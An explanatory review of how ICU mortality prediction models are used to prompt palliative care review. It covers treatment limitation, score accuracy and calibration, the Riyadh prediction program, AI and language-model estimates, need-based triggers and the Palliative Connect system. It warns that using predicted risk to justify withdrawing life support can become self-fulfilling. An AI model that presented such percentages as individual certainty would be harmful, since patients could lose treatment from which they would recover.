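# Mortality predictions as prompts for palliative care review in intensive care: benefits, workload and self-fulfilling decisions

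## Dying in intensive care, palliative care and mortality scores

Some hospitals run a mortality model, a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's probability of dying within a stated period. When the estimate is high, clinicians receive a prompt to consider palliative care, in the form of an alert, a list entry or an automatic order. Palliative care deals with the symptoms, distress and decisions of serious illness, and patients can have it alongside treatment to prolong life. These prompts are particularly difficult to use in the intensive care unit (ICU), because a prediction of death can contribute to the death if it influences a decision to stop life support. Many ICU patients stay alive only as long as a machine or a drug infusion supports them, and doctors and families regularly decide to stop that support.

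### How patients die in intensive care

An ICU supports failing organs while doctors treat the underlying illness. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Vasopressor drugs keep blood pressure up, and dialysis filters the blood when the kidneys cannot. Most patients survive. *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) followed 111,354 adults admitted to 67 Swedish units between 2019 and 2024, and 22% died within 30 days.

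Because organ support can continue for weeks in a patient who will not recover, death in intensive care usually follows a decision to limit treatment. Such a decision, called a treatment limitation, can mean not starting, not increasing, or stopping a life-sustaining treatment. Of the Swedish patients who died within 30 days, 71.5% had a treatment limitation on record. When the ICU's own doctors made the decision, they did so a median of 12 hours after admission.

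The pattern is similar internationally but depends heavily on national wealth. Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025), in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income*, classified 10,547 ICU deaths from 36 countries, using data from 2015 and 2016. Staff had withheld treatment in 37.7% of cases and withdrawn it in 38.8%. Another 16.8% of patients died after failed cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and 6.1% were brain-dead. In high-income countries, 80% of deaths followed withholding or withdrawal. In the lower-middle-income group, which had only 157 patients, 71% followed failed CPR.

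More than a third of the Swedish patients with a treatment limitation were alive at 30 days. Survival differs greatly depending on whether doctors withhold a new treatment or withdraw a current one. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules*, an older study of 43 units, found that half of the patients with treatment withheld died in the ICU. After withdrawal, 95% died there, and the median time to death was one day. The French doctors withdrew treatment mainly from sicker and more machine-dependent patients, so the difference in death rates doesn't measure the effect of withdrawal alone.

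### Palliative care, comfort care, hospice and do-not-resuscitate orders

Families and clinicians often confuse these terms, which causes much of the trouble with prompts. Palliative care does not depend on a prognosis. In *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026) treat it as part of intensive care from the day of admission, often best given together with life-sustaining treatment. ICU doctors and nurses provide much of it themselves and call in a specialist team for harder cases.

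Comfort care is narrower than palliative care because it aims only to relieve suffering, after the patient or the clinicians have stopped or declined life-prolonging treatment. Hospice is a palliative care service for people near the end of life, but much palliative care is unrelated to hospice. Hospice Foundation of America's *The Difference Between Hospice Care and Palliative Care* (2024) gives the American criterion for hospice as a terminal illness with a life expectancy under six months.

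A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order tells staff not to attempt CPR if the patient's heart stops. It leaves every other treatment in place, so a patient with a DNR order can be on a ventilator and recovering. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* (Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues, 2026) compared American patients by the strictest order on their chart in the first 24 hours. Hospital mortality was 26% among patients with a limit on resuscitation (including orders against intubation) and 74% among those with comfort measures only, who were also sicker on arrival. Sviri and colleagues warn, however, that in practice DNR orders occasionally turn into "do not care" orders, with staff avoiding patients who need more attention.

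Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment means stopping a treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die. When withdrawing a ventilator, staff either reduce the support gradually, often leaving the breathing tube in place, or stop it quickly and remove the tube. According to *Intensive care clinicians' experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation* (2025), gradual weaning makes breathlessness easier to control and gives the family more time, while removing the tube avoids a drawn-out death but risks gasping and a blocked airway.

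### Who decides when the patient cannot

Over 80% of ICU patients lack the capacity to take part in these decisions, according to Sara and Walker's *Utilising Palliative Care Expertise in Critically Ill Patients* (2025), and only a minority of those patients have stated their wishes in advance. Someone else must then decide. In the American model, this surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen ("substituted judgment") or, if nobody knows the patient's wishes, what is in the patient's best interests. Sviri and colleagues cite one systematic review in which surrogates wrongly predicted the patient's preference in about a third of cases, and another in which at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt, sometimes for years.

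Other countries give the family less power. *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* (Beil, van Heerden and colleagues, 2023) collects the rules from ten countries and regions. In England and Norway the intensive care doctor decides, and English guidance expects that doctor to consult the family first. Canadian doctors may withhold a treatment on their own authority but need the substitute decision-maker's consent to withdraw one. Israeli law forbids withdrawing continuous treatment but permits stopping intermittent therapies. In Sweden the responsible doctor decides but must consult at least one other licensed professional. Hägglöf and colleagues found a documented consultation with next of kin in 34% of the treatment limitations that began in the ICU there.

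### Why palliative specialists come late

Sara and Walker reviewed all 121 deaths in two London ICU wards over seven months of 2019. Doctors had referred 28 of these patients (23%) to the palliative care team, at a median of two days before death. The team never saw ten of the 28 in person, usually because the request came on the day of death or the day before. *Specialist palliative care in different intensive care unit populations* (Tenge, Bosbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five days between ICU admission and the first specialist visit at University Hospital Düsseldorf. The hospital's surgical ICUs requested about 132 consultations for 3,900 admissions in 2024, or roughly 3%.

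This has several causes. Many ICU doctors believe that they already control symptoms well. The Düsseldorf records cast some doubt on this, since the palliative team noted pain in 75% of the patients it saw and the ICU teams in 37%, though the two groups used different forms. Many doctors also associate palliative care with giving up, so they wait until the prognosis is certain. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) point out in *The PALLI-AI Framework* that clinicians also tend to overestimate survival and that palliative care specialists are scarce.

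Hospitals responded by leaving less of the choice to individual doctors. Golestani and Bollig (2026), in *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit*, describe how hospitals adopted checklists of "triggers" such as advanced cancer, prolonged ventilation, repeated ICU admission or failure of several organs. Between 14% and 20% of ICU patients meet the common criteria. Professional guidance now supports a similar approach. Marshall, Davis and Fogelman (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU*, suggest proactive palliative or ethics consultation for patients who may no longer benefit from critical care, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

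Sara and Walker applied one such checklist to the 93 patients whom nobody had referred, and 70 met at least one criterion. This is limited evidence for triggers because the study included only people who had died, so it cannot show how many survivors the same checklist would have flagged. A mortality model automates the checklist and replaces its fixed criteria with an estimated risk, which still measures danger rather than a patient's or family's need for help.

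### A simple mortality score

One mortality score is the Simplified Acute Physiology Score 3 (SAPS3), which Swedish units use to compare their results. It assigns points for the patient's condition before intensive care (such as age and chronic disease), the circumstances that led to the admission, and the physiological disturbance on arrival. An equation fitted to Swedish patients converts the total into a probability of death within 30 days. The median patient in the study by Hägglöf and colleagues had 56 points and an estimated risk of 13.5%.

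The meaning of a mortality score depends partly on the period it covers. APACHE IVa (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), an American score built from first-day measurements, estimates the risk of death before leaving hospital. A patient who goes to a nursing home on day 10 and dies there on day 20 counts as a death for the Swedish version of SAPS3 but as a survivor for APACHE IVa. Both scores give a probability, whereas some early computer programs were designed to identify which individual patients would die.

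Researchers judge a model by comparing its estimates with what happened. In a hypothetical group of 100 ICU patients, 20 die within 30 days. The model issues a prompt for every patient whose estimated risk is above a threshold of 50%.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No prompt | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of survivors it did not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. A clinician who receives a prompt usually wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who die, here 16 of 24, or 67%. This value falls when death is rarer. On a ward where 5% of patients die, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 30%. Raising the threshold normally produces fewer false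 alarms and more missed deaths.

Researchers also assess the discrimination and calibration of the risk estimates themselves. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers express it as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70% die.

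A model can discriminate well between patients who die and those who survive but still be poorly calibrated. In the 136,236 American admissions that Nyambod and colleagues studied, APACHE IVa had a good AUC of 0.866 but predicted that 11.8% of patients would die in hospital, when 8.9% did. A hospital that used such a model's percentages to set its threshold would send prompts for some patients whose real risk was below that threshold.

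### One patient, and two uses of a prediction

Ruth Keller is an invented patient, aged 74, with chronic lung disease. She arrives on a Monday evening with severe pneumonia, and the ICU team sedates her and connects her to a ventilator. Overnight her kidneys fail and she starts dialysis. On Tuesday morning the hospital's mortality model estimates her risk of death within 30 days at 70%, using her age, diagnoses, blood results and vital signs from the electronic record. The threshold for a prompt is 50%, so the system sends one to the intensive care doctor, who agrees to a palliative care consultation.

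The palliative team comes that afternoon. It changes Keller's drugs, because she is breathless and agitated whenever the sedation lightens, and talks to her daughter, whom Keller appointed as her surrogate. The daughter has taken the dialysis as a sign of recovery. On Wednesday everyone meets, within the 24 to 48 hours after admission that American guidelines recommend for a first family meeting. The doctor explains that of 100 patients with this risk, about 70 would die and 30 would live, and that nobody can tell which group Keller is in. The daughter says her mother would put up with oxygen at home but has always dreaded permanent nursing care. They agree to a time-limited trial of full ventilation and dialysis for five more days, with a DNR order in the meantime, and plan to meet again on Monday.

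Here the hospital used the prediction to start a review. The decision itself was based on Keller's condition, her known wishes and her response to treatment, which the team would continue to monitor.

Suppose instead that the doctor had used the 70% at the meeting to argue for stopping treatment, and that the team had removed the ventilator that evening. Keller would probably have died within a day or so. Her record would then show a high score followed by a death, and nobody could ever find out whether she had been one of the 30. Using a prediction to justify stopping treatment carries very different risks from using it to prompt a review. A false alarm that prompts a review takes up some staff time and perhaps leads to a frightening conversation, whereas one that justifies withdrawal can lead to the death of someone who would have recovered. Mora-Delgado and colleagues therefore ask developers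 to ensure that a prediction cannot, unnoticed, trigger the withdrawal that confirms it.

The two uses are harder to keep apart in practice than in principle. Among the Düsseldorf patients, the share with a DNR order rose from 43% before the palliative consultation to 69% afterwards. Nearly nine in ten of the patients died in hospital, and the study had no comparison group, so many of those orders may have been right and would have been written anyway. But a review that begins with a prediction of death often ends in a treatment limitation, and the doctor who leads the family meeting has usually seen the prediction.

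## What a mortality score says about one patient, and what it leaves out

Ruth Keller's 70% is the estimated share of patients like her who die. It cannot show whether Keller herself will die, and it does not measure how much she or her daughter needs palliative care. Doctors and hospitals have tried to use mortality scores both to predict individual deaths and to judge the need for palliative care.

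### A program that predicted individual deaths

In the mid-1980s, doctors at a military hospital in Riyadh set out to identify intensive care patients who were certain to die. *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* (Chang, Jacobs and Lee, 1988) describes the computer program they built, which they hoped would give doctors an objective aid in deciding whether to continue or withdraw aggressive treatment.

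The program started from APACHE II, an earlier version of the APACHE IVa score. APACHE II gives points for 11 physiological measurements, the level of consciousness, age and chronic disease. Its developers had intended it for a single assessment on admission. The Riyadh doctors argued that one assessment cannot reflect an illness that changes daily, so they scored every patient every day. They then raised the score of any patient with failing organs:

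organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + coefficient)

The coefficients came from death rates among more than 5,500 earlier patients. They ranged from 0.022 for one failing organ on its first day to 0.100 for three or more organs from the fifth day onwards. The program predicted death if a patient met any of these conditions:

- a score above 35 on the first day
- a first-day score between 31 and 35 that did not fall by more than 2.5 points by the second day
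- a later score above 27 that had risen by more than 2.5 points since the day before
- a score that climbed gradually past 35

Suppose a patient has three failing organs, and the APACHE II score rises from 23 on the first day to 26 on the second. The coefficients for those days are 0.080 and 0.095, so the corrected scores are 24.8 and 28.5. The second score is above 27 and has risen by 3.6 points, so the program predicts death. Without the correction, the patient would stay below the cut-off. The program restarted its count after surgery or a major complication of treatment, and it made no prediction for patients who met none of the conditions.

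Chang and his colleagues derived these rules from 100 patients and tested them on the next 210, of whom 72 died. The program predicted 37 of those deaths and did not predict death for any patient who survived. The doctors did not use it to withdraw treatment during the study. They did consult it once, to justify continuing full treatment for a patient they had judged hopeless, and that patient survived.

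*Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) reports a later, larger validation on 831 patients whose doctors could not see the predictions. The program predicted 109 of the 290 deaths, again without predicting the death of any patient who survived. In a separate comparison on 227 patients, 11% to 17% of the deaths that doctors and nurses predicted did not happen, while the program made no such errors.

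### What a perfect record can prove

A run of 109 correct predictions does not rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. If the program is wrong about a fraction *p* of the patients it expects to die, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^109, which is still 5% when *p* is 2.7%. A program that is wrong about one in 37 of these patients would therefore have a perfect record in one out of 20 validations of this size. By the statisticians' "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*, which is 2.75% for 109 trials.

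Chang and colleagues had applied the same rule to their earlier test, but they divided by all 210 patients and got 1.4%, which is a limit on false predictions per admission. The family of a patient who the program predicts will die needs to know how often such predictions are wrong. Dividing by the 37 predicted deaths gives a limit for that rate of about 8%.

Errors appeared when doctors applied the program to more patients. Chang and Bihari report that it predicted 136 deaths among 3,498 consecutive admissions at Guy's Hospital in London. Six of those 136 patients survived, so 4.4% of the predictions were wrong. The specificity was still 99.8%, which can easily give a false impression of safety, because nearly 3,000 patients survived and the program had correctly made no prediction for almost all of them.

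The Guy's study also estimated the savings if doctors had stopped treatment on the day of each prediction and the patient had died the next day. The total, which includes the cost of caring for the six people who lived, was £745,213, enough to treat 500 uncomplicated heart surgery patients.

### The program in other hospitals

Results elsewhere were worse. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients at a teaching hospital. It identified only 14.8% of the 209 deaths, or about 31 patients, and made three false predictions, so nearly one in ten of its predictions of death was wrong. All three errors came late in the series, and the researchers suspected a recent change in the unit's antibiotic policy. If they were right, a score that had meant certain death no longer did once treatment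 changed. They would not recommend the program for general use without a careful explanation of its dangers.

*Use of daily Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II scores* reports a much larger test, covering 3,350 admissions to four university-affiliated units in 1991. Rogers and Fuller checked three rules that should each have predicted death with certainty.

| Rule, using daily APACHE II scores | Patients who met it | Died in hospital |
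|---|---|---|
| Above 35 on admission | 229 | 158 (69%) |
| 30 to 35 on admission, falling by 3 points or less the next day | 110 | 68 (62%) |
| Above 27 on any day, after rising by more than 2 points | 230 | 110 (48%) |

When Rogers and Fuller tightened the rules enough to avoid every false prediction, the rules found too few deaths to be useful.

These were the Riyadh group's rules for plain APACHE II scores, without the correction for organ failure. The correction could not have fixed the first rule, because it only raises scores and the cut-off is 35 in both versions. Almost all of the 71 patients who survived with a score above 35 would also have exceeded the cut-off with the correction, apart from any who had just had surgery or fell under another of the program's exceptions.

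In the original paper, Chang and colleagues noted that all patients with scores above 35 had died in Riyadh, compared with 84% in an earlier American series. They suggested that their cautious scoring of consciousness might explain the difference, and advised every unit to validate the cut-offs for at least a year before using them.

### Why good models disagree about the same patient

In the mid-1990s, statisticians who worked on severity scores showed that models could agree well about groups of patients and still give the same patient considerably different risks. They therefore warned against using a cut-off to decide one patient's treatment. Better cut-offs would not have removed these differences between models.

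The models can disagree in this way even if neither is mistaken. For example, 200 patients might fall into four equal groups. Model A's prediction depends only on whether a patient has chronic lung disease, and Model B's depends only on whether the patient has kidney failure.

| | Patients | Died | Risk from Model A | Risk from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 50 | 5 | 30% | 20% |
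| Lung disease only | 50 | 15 | 60% | 20% |
| Kidney failure only | 50 | 25 | 30% | 70% |
| Both conditions | 50 | 45 | 60% | 70% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom Model A gives a 60% risk, 60 die, and of the 100 to whom Model B gives a 70% risk, 70 die. Each model also predicts the correct total of 90 deaths. Yet a patient with lung disease and working kidneys has a 60% risk according to Model A and a 20% risk according to Model B. With a threshold of 50%, that patient's doctor receives a prompt only if the hospital uses Model A.

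Real models use many more variables, which makes such gaps smaller but doesn't eliminate them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, on several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for some patients. The conflicts affected some patients more than others, and larger, more accurate models had fewer of them. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* also found that models for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins performed similarly overall but often gave very different estimates for the same patient.

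Riley and colleagues, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should show the uncertainty around each patient's estimate. Keller's doctor might then see "70%, plausible range 50% to 85%" (invented figures). The range would help at a family meeting, but the estimate would still not be conclusive.

### How accurate current models are

AI models rank patients by risk of death better than conventional scores do. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* (Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies with about 500,000 ICU admissions. The AI models had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.97, which was 0.04 to 0.19 higher than the conventional scores in the same studies. Their pooled sensitivity was 84.5% and their pooled specificity was 79.1%. In a unit where 20% of patients die, these figures give a positive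 predictive value of about 50%, so about half of the flagged patients would survive.

Models did better in studies from a single hospital than in studies from several, which suggests that part of their advantage is specific to the hospital. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a neural network to predict death before leaving hospital in patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Its AUC was about 0.90 on later patients from the same hospital, but fell to 0.81 when they applied it without retraining to 54,696 patients in 205 other American hospitals. Averaging five versions of the model raised the AUC to 0.825 among the patients who also had an APACHE IVa prediction, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa itself. A simpler, widely used machine-learning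 method did as well as the neural network.

Accuracy varied widely between hospitals. Among 115 hospitals with enough deaths to analyse, the middle half had AUCs between 0.776 and 0.858. Accuracy also depended on record-keeping. For patients with no charted level of consciousness, the AUC was 0.775, slightly below APACHE IVa's.

Uddin and colleagues also examined the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, whom a prompting system would be most likely to flag. In the Boston groups, 62% to 67% of these patients died before discharge, but only 48% did in the other hospitals. These records date from 2014 and 2015, so the exact figures may differ today, but a hospital that installs a model from elsewhere should expect a similar loss of accuracy until its own data show otherwise.

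An earlier version of the same model had another common problem. Its inputs included the total length of the ICU stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over. The researchers found the mistake in an audit and withdrew the earlier results. The AUC fell by about 0.02 when they removed this input, although they changed other inputs at the same time.

#### Calibration

The predicted percentages are less reliable than the ranking of patients by risk. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* points out that calibration is what matters when a doctor discusses a predicted risk with a family, yet most published validations of ICU scores report only discrimination. Pradhan and colleagues could not pool the calibration results in their review because the studies measured calibration in too many different ways.

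A model's predicted risks can be spread too widely or too narrowly. Researchers often measure this with a calibration slope, which is 1.0 when the spread is right. After a correction based on Boston data, the Boston model had a slope of 0.72 in the 205 hospitals, so its high predictions were too high and its low predictions too low. The uncorrected percentages were far too high everywhere, because the researchers had trained the model on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, a common technique when deaths are rare. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* reports the opposite fault, with risks spread too narrowly. The best of its models had an AUC of 0.802 in the same multi-hospital database.

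A hospital cannot choose a threshold from an AUC, and *ICare-DT* (2026) is an extreme example. This "digital twin" continuously forecasts the course of an ICU patient's illness, and its forecast of death within 48 hours had a respectable AUC of 0.798. But almost all of its 11,498 estimates were below 10%. A threshold of 15% would have flagged three patients at most, and the 50% threshold at Keller's hospital would have flagged practically none. The developers had not built a separate component for predicting death, so these results don't test the system's main purpose.

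*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies validated their models externally and that very little testing was done on patients as they arrived. Many groups also reuse the same two American databases, so their results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Many of the deaths in such databases followed a withdrawal of treatment, which also makes the models' accuracy harder to interpret.

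#### Doctors and general language models

Even with these weaknesses, a score may be more accurate than unaided judgment. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) built a model that combined heart tracings with routine records from the Boston hospital. Its AUC was 0.90 for death within a day, 0.86 for death during the stay and 0.83 for death within a year. It outperformed both ICU clinicians and general language models on a sample of cases covering four outcomes, including death during the stay. Both groups improved when they could see its predictions. The model had an advantage, because its test patients came from the hospital that supplied its training data.

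General-purpose language models can estimate the risk of death without any training on the outcomes of ICU patients. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model from OpenAI, 18 facts about each of 435 patients with a brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom died in hospital. The model's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.87, depending on the wording of the instructions, compared with 0.91 for a machine-learning model trained on similar patients.

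The difference was much larger at a fixed threshold of 50%. The trained model flagged about 67 patients, of whom 50 died. The language model flagged about 237 with plain instructions. When the researchers added examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died, it flagged about 301, of whom 216 survived. The language model ranked patients fairly well, but a score of 50% did not correspond to a 50% risk of death, and the risk it did correspond to changed with the instructions. The researchers tested one model through its web interface in March 2026, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about later models.

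Language models may overestimate mortality even more when asked to reconsider. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which groups of language-model agents reviewed and revised their own estimates. Of the 761 revisions that crossed the threshold for predicting death, 757 changed the prediction from survival to death, and accuracy did not clearly improve.

### Risk of death and need for palliative care

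Even a perfectly accurate mortality model could flag the wrong patients for palliative care review. A patient who will almost certainly survive may be in severe pain, with relatives who disagree about treatment. Another patient may be close to death but comfortable, with a well-informed family and an ICU team that is managing their care well.

Cox, Ashana and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Clinical Palliative Care Trigger Status vs Actual Needs*, tested how closely the usual triggers match reported needs. They enrolled 257 patients who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours, together with one relative of each, in six units of the Duke University health system. They looked for nine triggers in the first two days:

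- cardiac arrest
- advanced cancer
- dementia
- a critical acute neurological condition
- admission from a nursing or rehabilitation facility
- difficulty with at least three basic daily activities
- two or more recent hospital admissions
- a recent ICU admission
- worsening organ failure

The relatives reported needs on a version of the Needs at the End-of-Life Screening Tool (NEST) adapted for intensive care. It has 13 questions and a total score from 0 (no need) to 130. The questions cover physical and psychological symptoms, social support, spiritual, cultural and ethical concerns, care at the end of life and how the hospital organises care. Cox and colleagues defined a total of 30 or more as serious need. A family could reach 30 with a few extreme problems or moderate problems in nearly every area.

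| | Trigger present (115) | No trigger (142) |
|---|---|---|
| Median NEST score | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| Serious overall need | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Later palliative care consultation | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| Died in hospital | 35.7% | 19.7% |

The triggers identified patients with serious need no better than chance, with a sensitivity of 45%, a specificity of 55% and an AUC of 0.50. Setting the cut-off for serious need anywhere between 10 and 50 points made little difference. Patients who met the triggers were, however, more likely to die.

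The study has limits that favour this result. It excluded patients whom doctors expected to die within a day and those about to move to comfort care, the groups in which risk and need probably coincide most often. Relatives answered after the patient had spent an average of nearly five days in intensive care, when some early problems may have passed. Their answers are also an imperfect guide to what a sedated patient feels.

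The NEST scores were closely related to communication. Relatives who rated their relationship with the ICU doctor as excellent had a median score of 15, and those who rated it as poor had a median of 79. Scores were only weakly related to symptoms of depression and anxiety. Much of what families reported may therefore have concerned how staff talked to them, which blood tests and vital signs don't measure. In some cases, a better conversation with the ICU doctor might help as much as a specialist.

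### Patients who receive consultations without a trigger

Another way to judge triggers is to compare them with the requests that doctors actually make. Secunda, Krolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of automated specialty palliative care in the intensive care unit*, examined 48,744 ICU admissions at a Chicago academic hospital between 2012 and 2017. They applied five common triggers:

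- admission to the ICU after at least ten days in hospital
- age over 80 with two or more life-threatening chronic conditions
- stage IV cancer
- cardiac arrest
- a brain haemorrhage that required a ventilator

About 22% of admissions met at least one of these triggers, but only 4% received a palliative care consultation. Of the 1,965 consultations, 986 (just over half) involved patients who met no trigger. On average, these patients were about four years younger than those who met one, stayed in intensive care three days longer, and waited longer for the consultation (6.6 days compared with 5.2). For both groups, doctors most often wanted help establishing the goals of care or managing symptoms. The heart units had a particularly large share of consultations without a trigger, partly because the hospital required a consultation before implanting a mechanical heart pump. That rule accounted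 for 89 of the 986.

This finding is weaker evidence against mortality-based prompts than it first appears, because the five crude criteria failed to identify many high-risk patients. Of the patients without a trigger, 49% died in hospital, compared with 58% of those with one, and the two groups were equally ill on admission. A mortality model that updates its estimate each day might find some of the patients the criteria missed. Simple severity scores on admission predicted who would receive a consultation better than the triggers did, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.72 against 0.65.

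Past consultations are also a poor measure of need. Doctors who associate palliative care with dying will request it mainly for dying patients, so a model that predicted their requests perfectly would reproduce that habit. Secunda and colleagues could not tell whether the patients who received a consultation needed one, or whether those who went without had unmet needs.

### Prompts based on need

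Cox and colleagues propose asking families directly about their needs and using the answers to decide which staff respond. A chaplain could see families with spiritual concerns, a social worker could help those with money problems, and nurses and respiratory therapists could deal with discomfort. Palliative specialists would concentrate on complex, severe or worsening needs. This division matters because a third of the families had serious needs overall and 78% had at least one serious individual need, far more families than specialists could see.

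Such a system needs somebody to answer a survey, preferably more than once, whereas a mortality model runs on data that staff already enter in the record. Cox and colleagues sent their survey automatically by email or text message, which they consider simple and inexpensive, but reaching everyone would be harder. They screened 1,179 patients, found 360 eligible pairs to approach, and obtained complete data from 257. Some of this loss came from research requirements, such as formal consent and the exclusion of patients who could decide for themselves. But the study also excluded patients with no available relative and relatives who could not complete the survey in English. A hospital would need staff, interpreters or other ways to include them, or its prompts would favour patients whose relatives are available and fluent in English.

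A questionnaire completed by clinicians avoids some of this work, but the answers can still depend on the patient's risk of death. Spadaro, Azzolina and colleagues (2025), in *Early Detection of Palliative Care Needs in Critically Ill Patients*, tested a questionnaire called NECPAL on 85 patients in an Italian ICU. Clinicians first answer whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, then answer questions about requests for palliative care, general decline and specific diseases. The tool identified 28 patients as having palliative needs. Nine of them died in the ICU, compared with one of the other 57. Because the main outcome was the prediction of ICU death, the study shows that NECPAL identifies patients at risk of dying, but not whether those patients had more unmet needs.

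Family surveys can miss patients too, because people report only the needs they are aware of. In the Duke study, half of the relatives of patients with a trigger expected the patient to survive, and more than a third of those patients died in hospital. Keller's daughter saw dialysis as a sign of recovery, and a relative who believes that is unlikely to ask for help preparing for a death.

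## From score to consultation: the systems that have been built

Keller's doctor received a prompt on Tuesday morning because the hospital had already decided which data to use, how far ahead to predict, what level of risk should trigger a prompt and whom to notify. Hospitals have made these choices very differently. Some of their systems brought many more patients to palliative care, while one that started in an ICU changed so little that the hospital switched it off.

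### The parts of a prompting system

A prompting system begins with a data feed, a program that copies diagnoses, blood results, vital signs and other entries from the electronic record and passes them to the model. The feed can supply only what staff have entered so far. But developers usually train models on completed records, which include items added later, such as the diagnosis codes that American hospitals finalise for billing after discharge. A model that relies on these later items will do worse in live use than it did in development. Uddin and colleagues' Boston model had this fault because it used total length of stay, which is known only once the stay ends.

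The model estimates the risk of death within a time horizon, which hospitals have set at anything from a month to a year. The community hospitals in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients* used 30 days. *Supporting Acute Advance Care Planning with Precise, Timely Mortality Risk Predictions* (Wang, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at NYU Langone in New York that used two months. The horizon determines which patients the system flags. A previously healthy 40-year-old with septic shock may have a high risk of dying this month but, if she survives, a fairly ordinary risk afterwards. Someone with a slowly advancing cancer may have a low risk this month and a high risk later. In an ICU, a short horizon mostly picks out patients whose organs are failing now, and a long one adds those whose chronic disease will probably kill them after they leave.

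A hospital can set a fixed threshold for predicted risk of death, such as the 50% used at Keller's hospital, but the number of prompts will then vary from day to day. Or it can rank its patients by risk and refer only as many as the palliative team can see. Ranking keeps the team's workload steady, but the cut-off changes with the mix of patients. A patient who narrowly misses referral on a day with many very sick patients may be sicker than the top-ranked patient on a quieter day.

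Money can also influence the choice of threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Mass General Brigham pilot AI helped optimize palliative care utilization* reports that, before launching a pilot in Massachusetts, the health system had calculated that raising one hospital's hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2% would mean 15 more referrals and a possible saving of $411,825 a year. A threshold set to reach a target like that would have little to do with what patients need.

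The prompt then goes to the treating doctor, to the palliative team or to an operator who watches the whole hospital. That person may see the number, a category such as "high risk", or only a suggestion that the patient could benefit from palliative care. Keller's doctor saw 70% and took the figure into the family meeting. If the screen had shown only a suggestion, the doctor could still have called the palliative team but would have had no percentage to quote.

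At some hospitals, a person screens the score before it reaches the treating doctor. *Proactive Identification of Palliative Care Patients*, from the American organisation Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), describes such a system at Mayo Clinic. A palliative care nurse sees the score first and decides whether to message the attending doctor, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. The attending doctor then decides whether to sign an already prepared consultation order.

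This is an opt-in design, because nothing happens until a doctor signs. In an opt-out design, the consultation goes ahead unless the doctor objects. Atrius Health, an American medical group, uses a mild version in which a nurse reviews the high-scoring patients and each patient's primary care doctor then has two weeks to tell the team not to approach the patient. Hospitals need something faster and often use a default order, where the computer automatically orders a consultation unless the treating clinician cancels it. A default order is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers behaviour without removing any option.

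### Palliative Connect

The best-known opt-out system is Palliative Connect, which the University of Pennsylvania tested on the general medical wards of one hospital. *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019) compares eight weeks without the system to eight weeks with it. The model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. On the second day in hospital, every patient with a risk above 30% was due for a palliative care consultation unless the ward team declined.

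The researchers counted 22 consultations among 138 high-risk admissions before the change and 85 among 134 afterwards. The share of these patients who had a consultation rose almost fourfold, from 16% to 63%. The paper gives the increase as 74%, which fits the counts only if one divides the 63 extra consultations by the later total of 85 instead of the earlier total of 22. Two other published percentages follow the same pattern.

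| | Before | After | Published increase | Usual calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 22 | 85 | 74% | 286% |
| Advance care planning notes | 23 | 37 | 38% | 61% |
| Referrals to palliative care at home | 9 | 23 | 61% | 156% |

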